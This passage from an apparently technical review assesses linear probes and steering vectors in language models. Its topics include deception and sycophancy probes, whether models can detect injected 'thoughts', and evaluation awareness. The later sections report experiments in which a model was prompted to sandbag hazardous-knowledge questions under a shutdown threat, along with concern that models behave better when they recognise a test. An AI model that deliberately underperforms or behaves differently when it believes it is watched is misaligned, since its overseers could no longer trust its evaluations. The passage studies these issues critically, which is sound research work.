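s·(h + s) = s·h + ‖s‖²

Steering at that layer therefore raises the probe's score by the same amount for every question, yet for a third of the questions it makes the model less likely to give the intended answer. The answers must depend on more than the probe's score.

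Across datasets, two measures of the geometry of the activations helped predict how well steering worked. Braun and colleagues measured the first, agreement, as the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The second, d′, is the distance between the two classes along the vector divided by their spread. In the bell-curve model, a d′ of 1.05 corresponds to a probe accuracy of 70 percent. Datasets with high values had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way. The two classes overlapped heavily along the vector in the least steerable datasets and hardly at all in the most steerable ones.

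Braun reports that agreement and d′ both correlate significantly with steerability, but with 36 datasets a rank correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance. The lengths of the vectors show more clearly how much the datasets differed. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector s shorter. A typical single difference was about twice as long as s in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with s is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. So even for the behaviours that are easiest to steer, a typical pair of answers differs in a direction about 60 degrees from the steering vector.

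Closer agreement among the differences doesn't always improve steering. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, probably in part because every pair in a dataset then contained the same added text. But no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. Vectors from different prompt types had cosines as low as 0.07 with each other, although their average effects were similar. Agreement may therefore help compare behaviours when the prompts have the same form, but it can also come from something the prompts share.

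Braun also looked for better separating directions with logistic regression and with linear discriminant analysis, which takes into account how activations vary within each class. Both found directions along which even the least steerable datasets showed little or no overlap. However, Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations used to find the directions, and each activation had 4,096 coordinates. By Cover's count, a flat boundary could have separated them whatever their labels. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe could decode these behaviours in new examples, so it doesn't prove that some behaviours are separable but not steerable.

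### How a perfect probe can be a poor steering vector

The direction that separates two classes best can differ from the one that steers best when the activations vary along correlated axes. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

h = (y + n, n/3)

Here y is 1 if the behaviour is present and −1 if it is absent. The number n measures an unrelated property, such as how formal the text is, and follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.

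The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). A probe along this direction uses only the first coordinate, y + n. The classes are 2 apart with a spread of 2, so d′ is 1 and the accuracy is 69 percent. A probe with w = (1, −3) does much better, because

(y + n) − 3(n/3) = y

It classifies every example correctly, because the second coordinate cancels the noise in the first. Linear discriminant analysis looks for such directions with the formula

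w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages and Σ describes how the activations vary within the classes. If they vary equally and independently in all directions, w is just the difference of means.

For a fair comparison, the researcher can scale each steering vector to close the gap between the class averages along its own direction. The difference of means stays at (2, 0), and the perfect probe's vector becomes (0.2, −0.6), since 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 2. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, the perfect probe's vector has a tenth of the effect of the 69 percent probe's vector. In general, this fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

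If the later layers instead compute h₁ − 3h₂, both vectors change the result by 2. The perfect probe's vector does so mainly through the second coordinate, as if the text had become much less formal, so it may have more side effects. The better vector for steering therefore depends on what the later layers compute, which the probe scores don't measure.

### The same concepts for detection and steering

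*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods for detecting concepts and steering models. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which include it. In the detection test, a method scores every token of a new text, and the highest score counts for the whole text. Some texts are difficult because they use a word related to the concept with a different meaning.

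In the steering test, the model replies to ordinary instructions while the researchers try to make it include the concept. A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that writes about the bridge no matter what the user asks would therefore fail.

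Methods that work with activations, such as the difference of means, were best at detection. But prompting steered the models most effectively, and fine-tuning came second. Among the methods that add a direction, only ReFT-r1 was competitive with these two. Wu and colleagues designed it to learn a single direction for both tasks, by training it to detect a concept in texts and to make the model more likely to write texts with that concept. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means and ReFT-r1 on both tasks.

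The difference of means is thus among the best detectors in this comparison but well behind the best steering methods. One reason may be that detection is easier. The texts already contain the concept, so a detector can rely on their words, while steering has to make the model introduce the concept and still follow the instruction. The training data may also favour detection. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and the Gemma models wrote those without it, so a direction could partly capture which model wrote a text. That would help to detect many of the test examples but not to steer the model towards the concept. The difficult cases in the detection test partly guard against this, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too.

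### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy on one scale

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probe scores with steering effects for three properties in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: whether the assistant was deceptive, whether a situation was high-stakes, and whether a reply was sycophantic. They took steering directions from a difference of means, a logistic regression, and an attention probe, which is a logistic regression that also learns how much weight to give each token. They scaled every direction as in the two-coordinate example, so that a coefficient of 1 closes one class gap.

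They measured the effect of steering in two ways. First they showed the model a transcript without the property, steered only the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the property was present. The normalised indirect effect compares the model's judgement, D = P(YES) − P(NO), with and without steering:

NIE = (D_steered − D_absent) / (D_present − D_absent)

An NIE of 0 means that steering changed nothing. An NIE of 1 means that it changed the judgement as much as showing the model transcripts that really had the property. They also let the steered model write replies, and another language model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each reply showed the property. The table gives the results for test data of a different kind from the training data, with a steering coefficient of 1:

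| Test data | Direction | AUROC | NIE | Rating of replies, unsteered and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: same answer, honest or deceptive scenario | Difference of means | 0.992 | 0.00 | 2.1, 2.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.974 | −0.05 | 2.1, 2.3 |
| | Attention probe | 0.989 | 0.00 | 2.1, 2.3 |
| Deception: characters with a reason to lie | Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.13 | 6.7, 7.1 |
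| | Logistic regression | 0.706 | −0.02 | 6.7, 7.9 |
| | Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.09 | 6.7, 7.8 |
| High stakes: real conversations | Difference of means | 0.737 | 0.72 | 1.7, 1.9 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.12 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| | Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.25 | 1.7, 1.7 |
| Sycophancy: false sums | Difference of means | 0.802 | −0.92 | 1.0, 9.4 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.02 | 1.0, 1.0 |
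| | Attention probe | 0.861 | 0.54 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Directions with high AUROCs did not reliably have large steering effects. In the first deception test, all three directions detected the property almost perfectly, but steering with them barely changed the model's judgement. Across all 12 rows, the rank correlation between AUROC and NIE is about −0.36. That is too weak to show that better probes steer worse, especially since the rows share data, but it does not suggest that they steer better. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all three deception directions had an AUROC of 1.000, but their NIEs at a coefficient of 2 were 1.53, 0.56 and 0.13.

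In the high-stakes test and the second deception test, logistic regression detected the property best and steered worst, as in the two-coordinate example. The high-stakes AUROCs correspond to accuracies of about 67 to 70 percent in the bell-curve model. So three probes near the 70 percent threshold scored similarly, but the largest NIE was six times the smallest.

Sycophancy was an exception to this pattern, with the attention probe the best of the three at both tasks. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the data's format partly explains this. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference, while the attention probe could learn to focus on that word. A difference of means at the last token alone detected sycophancy even better, with an AUROC of 0.879, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with it.

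The sycophancy probes may also have partly detected agreement. In the training data, 29 percent of the non-sycophantic replies agreed with a user who was right. A probe that only detected agreement would give these replies the same score as the sycophantic ones and rank all other pairs correctly, so its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the proportion was similar in the test with false sums, such a probe would have scored higher than the difference of means and the logistic regression in the table, and almost as high as the attention probe. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge they did not check for this.

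The common scale makes the interventions comparable in size, but other differences remain. For high stakes and sycophancy, the AUROCs come from layers 20 and 19, while the steering was applied in layers 6 to 10, using a separate direction for each layer. The NIE also depends on how well the unsteered model tells the two kinds of transcript apart, because its denominator is the difference between the model's unsteered judgements of them. On high-stakes examples like those in training, the NIE for the difference of means ranged from −4.30 to 1.57. Since D can only vary between −1 and 1, the unsteered judgements in that test differed by at most 2/5.87, or 0.34. Dividing by such a small number turns a modest change in judgement into a large NIE.

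Changing the model's judgement of a transcript also rarely changed what it wrote. In the high-stakes test, the difference of means moved the judgement by 0.72 of the natural gap, but the rating of the replies rose only from 1.7 to 1.9. The replies changed greatly only with the difference of means for sycophancy, which raised their rating from 1.0 to 9.4. However, the model's judgement moved in the opposite direction, and coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2 out of 10. At twice the strength, coherence fell to 1.0 and the sycophancy disappeared. The steering may have been too strong. Bajwa and Poesio added a full class gap at each of five successive layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total shift was probably much larger than one gap.

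## Whether a model can tell that it is being steered

Steering changes a model's activations but leaves the text it reads unchanged. In the experiments below, the property to decode is the steering itself. An outside probe can detect steering easily, but models report it much less reliably, and researchers disagree about what a correct report shows.

### Why an outside probe should succeed

Because steering adds a fixed vector, αv, it raises a linear probe's score by the same amount, α(w·v), for every input. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) work out how easy detection should be if the unsteered activations follow a bell curve with covariance Σ. The best detector is then linear, with w = Σ⁻¹v, and the steered and unsteered scores lie

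d′ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

standard deviations apart. A steering strength that allows 70 percent accuracy therefore allows 85 percent when doubled and 98 percent when quadrupled.

Steering is even easier to detect in high-dimensional activations. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so it is typically 64 units from the average. A steering vector of 6.4 units is only a tenth as long, but it gives a d′ of 6.4 and an accuracy of 99.9 percent, because very little of the natural variation is along v. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and steering is harder to detect in the directions where they vary more.

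The formula also applies only to a detector built for one known vector. If a researcher adds v in half of the steered trials and −v in the other half, the average shift is zero, and a single cutoff can detect either the trials with v or those with −v, but not both. A general detector of steering has to combine several directions or be nonlinear.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested a harder case where the probe reads a later token that received no vector. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, nine numbered sentences and added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to the tokens of one sentence. Then they asked the model which sentence had changed, and trained a probe to predict this from the activation where the answer would begin. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

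| Model | Layer of the injection | Probe accuracy (percent) | Accuracy of the model's answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

The gap in the first row is unsurprising because a model this early in training may not be able to follow the question. The gap in the last row is more informative, although the probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. Even on the untrained model, the probe's accuracy was 37 percent, compared with 11 percent for shuffled labels. Attention with random weights evidently carries some trace of the injection to later tokens, so a successful probe is not evidence that the model has learned to monitor itself.

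### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey added a vector for one of 50 random words to the residual stream, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

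Claude Opus 4.1 detected injections in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though by Wilson's method the true false positive rate could be almost 4 percent. A detector that catches 20 percent of injections and raises no false alarms is right 60 percent of the time when half the trials contain an injection. It would fail a 70 percent accuracy threshold, but a positive report would be strong evidence of an injection.

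A model might report an injected thought simply because the vector makes it more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, ran a similar control on a small model. They compared the question about an injected thought with a factual question whose answer is "no", at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect.

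Claude detected random vectors less often than word vectors. It detected none of the random vectors until they were as long as a word vector at four times the usual strength, and at that length it detected only 9 in 100.

### Training models to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report injections and name the concept. They used vectors for 500 concepts, along with trials that had no injection, a random vector, or a prompt suggesting the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. To see whether detection helps a model resist steering, they also steered five of the models towards a wrong answer on 150 factual questions, at six strengths. All values are percentages:

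| Model | Injections reported, before and after training | Concept named after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9, 95.5 | 71.2 | 21.2, 34.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8, 94.8 | 70.8 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0, 90.8 | 78.2 | 14.1, 39.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7, 86.9 | 68.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6, 85.5 | 71.4 | 24.2, 28.6 |
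| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0, 50.0 | 38.9 | 33.0, 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1, 43.3 | 29.1 | 33.0, 42.6 |

No trained model reported an injection on unmodified inputs in this test. The trained models were easier to steer than the originals, so detecting an injection did not help them resist it. The difference arose partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies made no sense, while the trained version stayed fluent and often gave the wrong answer.

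The training had other harmful effects. Gemma's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9 to 51.1 percent, and its score on school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests, up from 1 percent before the training.

Whether the trained model detects a steering vector depends on the vector's direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed test vectors in several ways other than the usual difference of means, and scaled them all to the same length. Gemma reported 64 to 96 percent of the vectors whose cosine with the difference-of-means vector was about 0.7 or higher, and at most 9 percent of those with a cosine below 0.3. They conclude that the model did not learn to detect anomalies in general. This is partly because the training data included random vectors, which the model learned to ignore.

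They also found that the shifts from different concepts turned towards a common direction in Gemma's later layers. When they predicted the resulting shift for new concepts and added it directly at the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as it was under normal steering. Adding the original concept vector at that layer did not have this effect. The common direction therefore affects the report, but at the last layer it could do so simply by making the words that begin a positive report more likely.

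### More than a push towards "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied detection in models not specially trained for it, mainly Gemma 3 27B. When they injected vectors for 500 concepts at their standard layer and strength, the model reported about 39 percent of the injections. It had no false positives with the original prompt, or with versions that told it to be sceptical or gave it another way to mention the concept.

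In experiments by Macar and colleagues, whether the model detected a concept depended on its vector's component along one direction and also on the rest of the vector. They divided the concepts into those the model usually detected and those it usually missed, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the direction. When they replaced the detected concepts' components along this direction with those of missed concepts, the detection rate fell from 66 to 39 percent. When they kept the original components and replaced the rest of each vector instead, it fell to 44 percent.

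They also subtracted pairs of concept vectors and injected the difference, v, in both directions. For 23 percent of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, it reported an injection for both v and −v. A single linear score cannot detect both without false positives, because if it is above the cutoff for v and −v, it is also above the cutoff without an injection.

Macar and colleagues traced the reports to features in the later layers that promote the answer "No". These features are most active without an injection and weaken when a vector pushes the activations far enough in either direction. Restoring 200 of them to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. In a separate test at a lower strength, suppressing refusal-related directions raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent.

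The untuned base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B detected injections reliably only after preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse replies. This seems to conflict with the base OLMo model's success at locating an altered sentence. One possible explanation is that choosing among nine sentences requires only a comparison, while a yes-or-no answer also requires a suitable cutoff. Schwarz's probes had a similar problem, as they ranked matched requests well but judged single requests poorly.

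### A signal that fades before the output

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered layers 21 to 42 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a fixed conversation. They then switched the steering off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was identical with and without steering, so the model could detect the steering only by attending to its stored activations from the earlier tokens.

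Given a plain description of the experiment, the model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. Anyone who read only the replies would conclude that the model had not detected the injection.

The team then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to activations from earlier layers. Comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" in this way is the same kind of untrained linear probe as the earlier comparison of "I" and "Sure". The signal appeared around layer 48 and was clearest around layers 58 to 62, where an injection brought the probability of "yes" close to 100 percent. It fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say the signal emerges in the middle layers, but it peaks close to the end of the network.

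The injection can therefore be decoded at layer 60, although the model's answer barely depends on it. This doesn't show that the model settles on "yes" and then conceals it, because the logit lens applies weights meant for the last layer, and the remaining layers may still be combining this signal with other evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they did not test this. The features that promote "No" in Gemma are another possible explanation.

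The prompt also affects whether the signal reaches the output. Adding a text arguing that language models can introspect raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. That corresponds to 70 percent accuracy on balanced data. Llama 3.3 70B was 75 percent accurate without the text but only 38 percent accurate with it, because it then answered "yes" in 97 percent of trials that had no injection. Low accuracy at reporting steering can therefore result from the wording of the prompt as well as from a lack of information.

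### Whether "yes" means "I am being steered"

A model could correctly answer whether it is being steered because its activations are unusual, without representing that anyone has altered them. In most of these experiments, activations are unusual in exactly the trials with an injection, so correct answers don't show whether the model detects the alteration or only the unusualness. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's norm exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing that it is being steered.

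To separate the two properties, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had passed the ordinary test, with few false positives and a fair number of detections, but both frequently described these new trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

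This is good evidence that the reports don't track steering specifically, but it doesn't show that the models lack access to their own activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a manipulated prompt also changes the activations, so a model might detect the change correctly and misidentify only its source. The model they tested did about as well when they falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights, which also suggests that it couldn't identify the kind of intervention.

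The type of disturbance does matter. Averaged over 16 prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" in Qwen by 21.1 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.24. But random directions are a weak control here too. Macar and colleagues' results are evidence against the explanation that steering simply pushes the model towards "yes", but the mechanism they describe is an anomaly detector, so the results fit the objection well.

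A model needs more than an anomaly signal to name the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine. At layer 62, the logit lens recovered up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which one it was. It almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Even so, the injected concept may persist in the stored activations, where later layers can read it as they would a topic mentioned in the text. An anomaly signal and a persisting concept could together produce every correct answer in these experiments.

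A better test would compare injections with prompts that evoke the same concept equally strongly. It would look for a direction that separates the two and check whether changing that direction changes the model's report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether the signal near layer 60 distinguishes an injection from a manipulated prompt.

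## Evaluation awareness and truthfulness near and above the threshold

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, so several teams have trained probes to detect evaluation awareness instead. Many of these probes score close to 70 percent accuracy, and the teams also tested whether interventions change the models' behaviour.

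### Six probes in one model

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed difference-of-means directions at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using six contrasts between answers. For the simplest, they wrote 203 questions asking whether the model knew it was being evaluated and contrasted the answers "Yes" and "No".

They then tested the probes on SAD, the Situational Awareness Dataset, where the task is to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. The table shows the four best probes, the weakest one and three controls. The last column gives accuracy, converted from AUROC with the bell-curve model.

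| Source of the score | Best layer | AUROC | Approximate accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct minus incorrect answers about where a prompt comes from | 24 | 0.829 | 75 |
| "Yes" minus "No" to questions about being evaluated | 23 | 0.816 | 74 |
| Answers to true-or-false questions about facts | 23 | 0.795 | 72 |
| Answers about which of two prompts comes from a test | 24 | 0.794 | 72 |
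| Weakest of the six probes | 71 | 0.642 | 60 |
| Number of special characters | – | 0.598 | 57 |
| Prompt length | – | 0.584 | 56 |
| Random direction | – | 0.517 | 51 |

Nguyen and colleagues picked each probe's layer by its AUROC on SAD itself, so the scores are biased somewhat upward. Luck can't explain them, though, because with 400 prompts, the best of 80 independent probes that ranked the prompts at random would typically reach an AUROC of only about 0.57.

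It is less clear that the probes detect evaluation awareness. The third direction comes from factual questions unrelated to tests, yet it does almost as well as the second. The best direction may also reflect something other than evaluation awareness. It averages correct minus incorrect answers, where the correct answer is "testing" for a test prompt and "deployment" for an ordinary one. If the training prompts are about evenly split, the averaging cancels most of the difference between the two words and leaves something like correctness. The probe trained directly on "testing" minus "deployment" was not among the best four.

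One possible explanation is that benchmark questions usually have a correct answer, while many user requests, such as one for a poem, do not. A direction related to truth or correctness could then separate the two kinds of prompt without representing the idea of a test. The probes often misclassified mathematical questions from real users as tests, which fits this explanation. The controls for length and special characters would not reveal such a confound. A text-only baseline that used all the words, like the baselines for harmful requests, would have been a stricter check.

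Nguyen and colleagues also applied the second probe to four datasets for testing models for deception. With the cutoff from SAD, it classified between 37 and 100 percent of the prompts as tests. They conclude that such evaluations may look artificial to models. The 100 percent comes from 1,494 versions of a single scenario about insider trading, so it is closer to one observation than to 1,494. If the probe detects prompt format, the result shows only that these datasets are formatted like benchmarks.

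### A tag in the prompt

A probe for monitoring awareness, a model's recognition that someone is watching its output, failed in a much simpler way. Removing a single tag from the prompts lowered its AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50. A probe that detected only the tag would give exactly these two values if the tag appeared in only one class. Raising the accuracy threshold from 70 to 99 percent would not have exposed this mistake, because the probe's original score was perfect.

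Prompt format is a more general version of the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined it in open models from seven families. When the models classified chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment, the best AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. A second test used a dataset by Devbunova that combines benchmark-style and casual wording with both evaluation and deployment contexts, so that a model can't succeed by recognising the format. No model scored above 0.622 on this test, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

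The team also trained probes like those of Nguyen and colleagues in 35 of the models. On SAD, the AUROC at each model's best layer ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. The highest value came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although models of that size were near chance at classifying transcripts themselves. Across models, a higher probe AUROC did not indicate that the model itself was better at recognising tests (rank correlation −0.11, not significant).

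The peak values also overstate how well the probes work. Averaged over all its layers, a typical model had an AUROC of about 0.53, and about a third of the models averaged below 0.5. In those models, the probe ranked the prompts in the wrong order at many layers. If a fixed contrast between "evaluation" and "deployment" points towards tests at some layers and away from them at others, reporting only the best layer selects one where it happens to point the right way.

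On the dataset that separates format from context, probes in ten Gemma models still reached peaks of 0.63 to 0.75, which is some evidence that the activations contain more than format. But the best layer often changed greatly between datasets. For the base version of Gemma 3 12B, it was layer 46 on SAD and layer 2 on the other dataset. Choosing the layer on SAD and keeping it for the other dataset would probably have given a lower score.

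Nayan and colleagues got a much higher score with logistic regression. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on original SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on altered versions of held-out prompts, while the model's accuracy fell from 58 to 34 percent. They conclude that the alterations disrupted the model's answers but left its representation intact. But the alterations mostly added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a fixed format or a statement that the assistant was "undergoing testing". A probe that recognised the unchanged part of each prompt, such as its topic, would still succeed.

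The model's accuracy also fell because Gemma labelled many more ordinary prompts as tests when the added statement told it that it was being tested, which is reasonable. A difference-of-means probe was near chance on the same data. Nayan and colleagues argue that this rules out leakage between the training and test prompts, but such a probe can hardly memorise individual prompts, so it would miss leakage that logistic regression could exploit.

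### When a model mentions the test

Reasoning models sometimes write that they are probably being tested. If a probe measures evaluation awareness, we might expect it to score higher on the prompts that lead to such statements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested for this relationship in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

The probes used the difference of means from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They were then tested on separating real user prompts from prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7, which corresponds to about 64 percent accuracy, while random directions stayed close to 0.5.

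Heidari and colleagues then generated three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Another language model rated how clearly each text showed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. The rank correlation between this rating and the probe's score did not exceed 0.19 in absolute value at any layer of any model.

Both results can hold because the AUROC compares MASK prompts with user prompts, while the correlation compares MASK prompts with each other. A probe that gave every MASK prompt a score of 1 and every user prompt a score of 0 would have a perfect AUROC, but it could not predict which MASK prompts made a model mention the test, because they would all have the same score.

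The second reason is that models rarely mentioned the test at all. At least 93.9 percent of each model's texts received a rating of 0, and almost all the others received a 1. If we treat the rating as a yes-or-no label, with a share p of positive texts, then

ρ = (2A − 1) √(3p(1 − p))

where ρ is the rank correlation and A is the AUROC for telling positive texts from the rest. Even a perfect probe, with A = 1, can't push the correlation above √(3p(1 − p)). For Olmo3-32B, where 6.1 percent of texts were positive, the maximum is 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, where only 0.17 percent were, it is 0.07.

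Heidari and colleagues argue that a probe for the relevant signal would produce a clearly non-zero correlation even with so many zeros, but by this calculation that can't be right for Nemotron. Their largest correlation, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for predicting which texts mention the test. So a probe with a correlation below 0.19 could be about as strong as one with an AUROC above 0.7.

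This is not good evidence for the probes, because random directions also produced sizeable correlations. The best random direction in Qwen3-32B reached 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, the best random direction matched or beat the trained one. Heidari and colleagues took the maximum over ten sets of random directions, which favoured the random directions, but the trained probes clearly did not stand out. The correlations are also absolute values, so some of the underlying correlations could have the wrong sign.

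The ratings are also uncertain. A second judge, which used a scale from 0 to 100 and had less detailed instructions, found awareness in 57 to 67 percent of the texts from post-trained Olmo models, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the first judge. The judges disagreed mostly on texts in which the model discussed its assigned role without mentioning a test. The probe's correlation with the ratings was low for both judges.

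### Attempts to change behaviour

Nguyen and colleagues tested their probe directions on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They asked Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Without special instructions, it answered 58.6 percent correctly. When the prompt said that it was being evaluated, that too much competence would lead to a shutdown, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible, its accuracy fell to 15.6 percent. They measured how much of this gap an intervention closed:

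recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering with the probe directions closed less than 5 percent of the gap, or about two percentage points of accuracy, at every strength tested. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed and had nothing to fear closed 83 percent of the gap.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't use the probe's representation when it sandbags. That is plausible, because the prompt told it directly to give wrong answers, and it could follow that instruction without using a representation of evaluation. But the steering may also have been too weak. They normalised the directions and multiplied them by at most 1. If that means they added vectors of length 1, the change would be tiny compared with typical activations in a model of this size, and the result would be poor evidence about which representations the model uses.

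Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder closed at most 25 percent of the gap. A feature for Japanese emoticons closed almost 22 percent, while features for accuracy and expert performance had little effect. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from disturbing the model rather than from making it believe it was deployed.

Heidari and colleagues used far stronger steering, with a vector as long as an average activation at full strength. Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the average rating for mentioning a test by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and sometimes produced no text. The directions can thus cause models to mention tests, even though the probe's score barely predicts when they do so without steering.

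A steering vector can do this simply by making the topic of evaluation more likely, much as a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge makes a model write about the bridge. Heidari and colleagues derived theirs from prompts that explicitly mentioned an evaluator. They used random directions as controls for classification and correlation but not for steering, so it is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the size of the disturbance.

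Nayan and colleagues found that in three models, steering a single layer changed the AUROC for classifying transcripts by at most 0.017. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered it from 0.676 to 0.552, while random vectors at the same layers changed it by only 0.009. They conclude that steering must target several layers to have an effect. But the single-layer tests used different models, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might also have responded to steering at one layer.

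The same intervention changed how often Llama complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 of 200 prompts. Llama complied more when steered towards "evaluation" and less when steered towards "deployment". This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behave better when they think they are being tested. It also conflicts with another of the team's experiments, in which telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 points. The direction clearly affects Llama's behaviour, but these results make it doubtful that the direction controls whether Llama believes it is being tested.

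### Neurons that affect both awareness and refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested individual neurons in the MLP layers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The team looked for neurons whose activations differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then replaced those activations with their averages over the other sentences.

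Replacing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated mentions of testing in QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. The share of replies that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4 percent. Replacing random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

To test whether the intervention also reduced awareness the model did not express, Feng and colleagues trained a probe on 280 SAD prompts. Its AUROC on 120 other prompts was 0.814, which corresponds to about 74 percent accuracy. They also used those 120 prompts to choose the layer, so the AUROC is somewhat too high. Even without this selection, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC with 120 prompts would be roughly 0.74 to 0.89.

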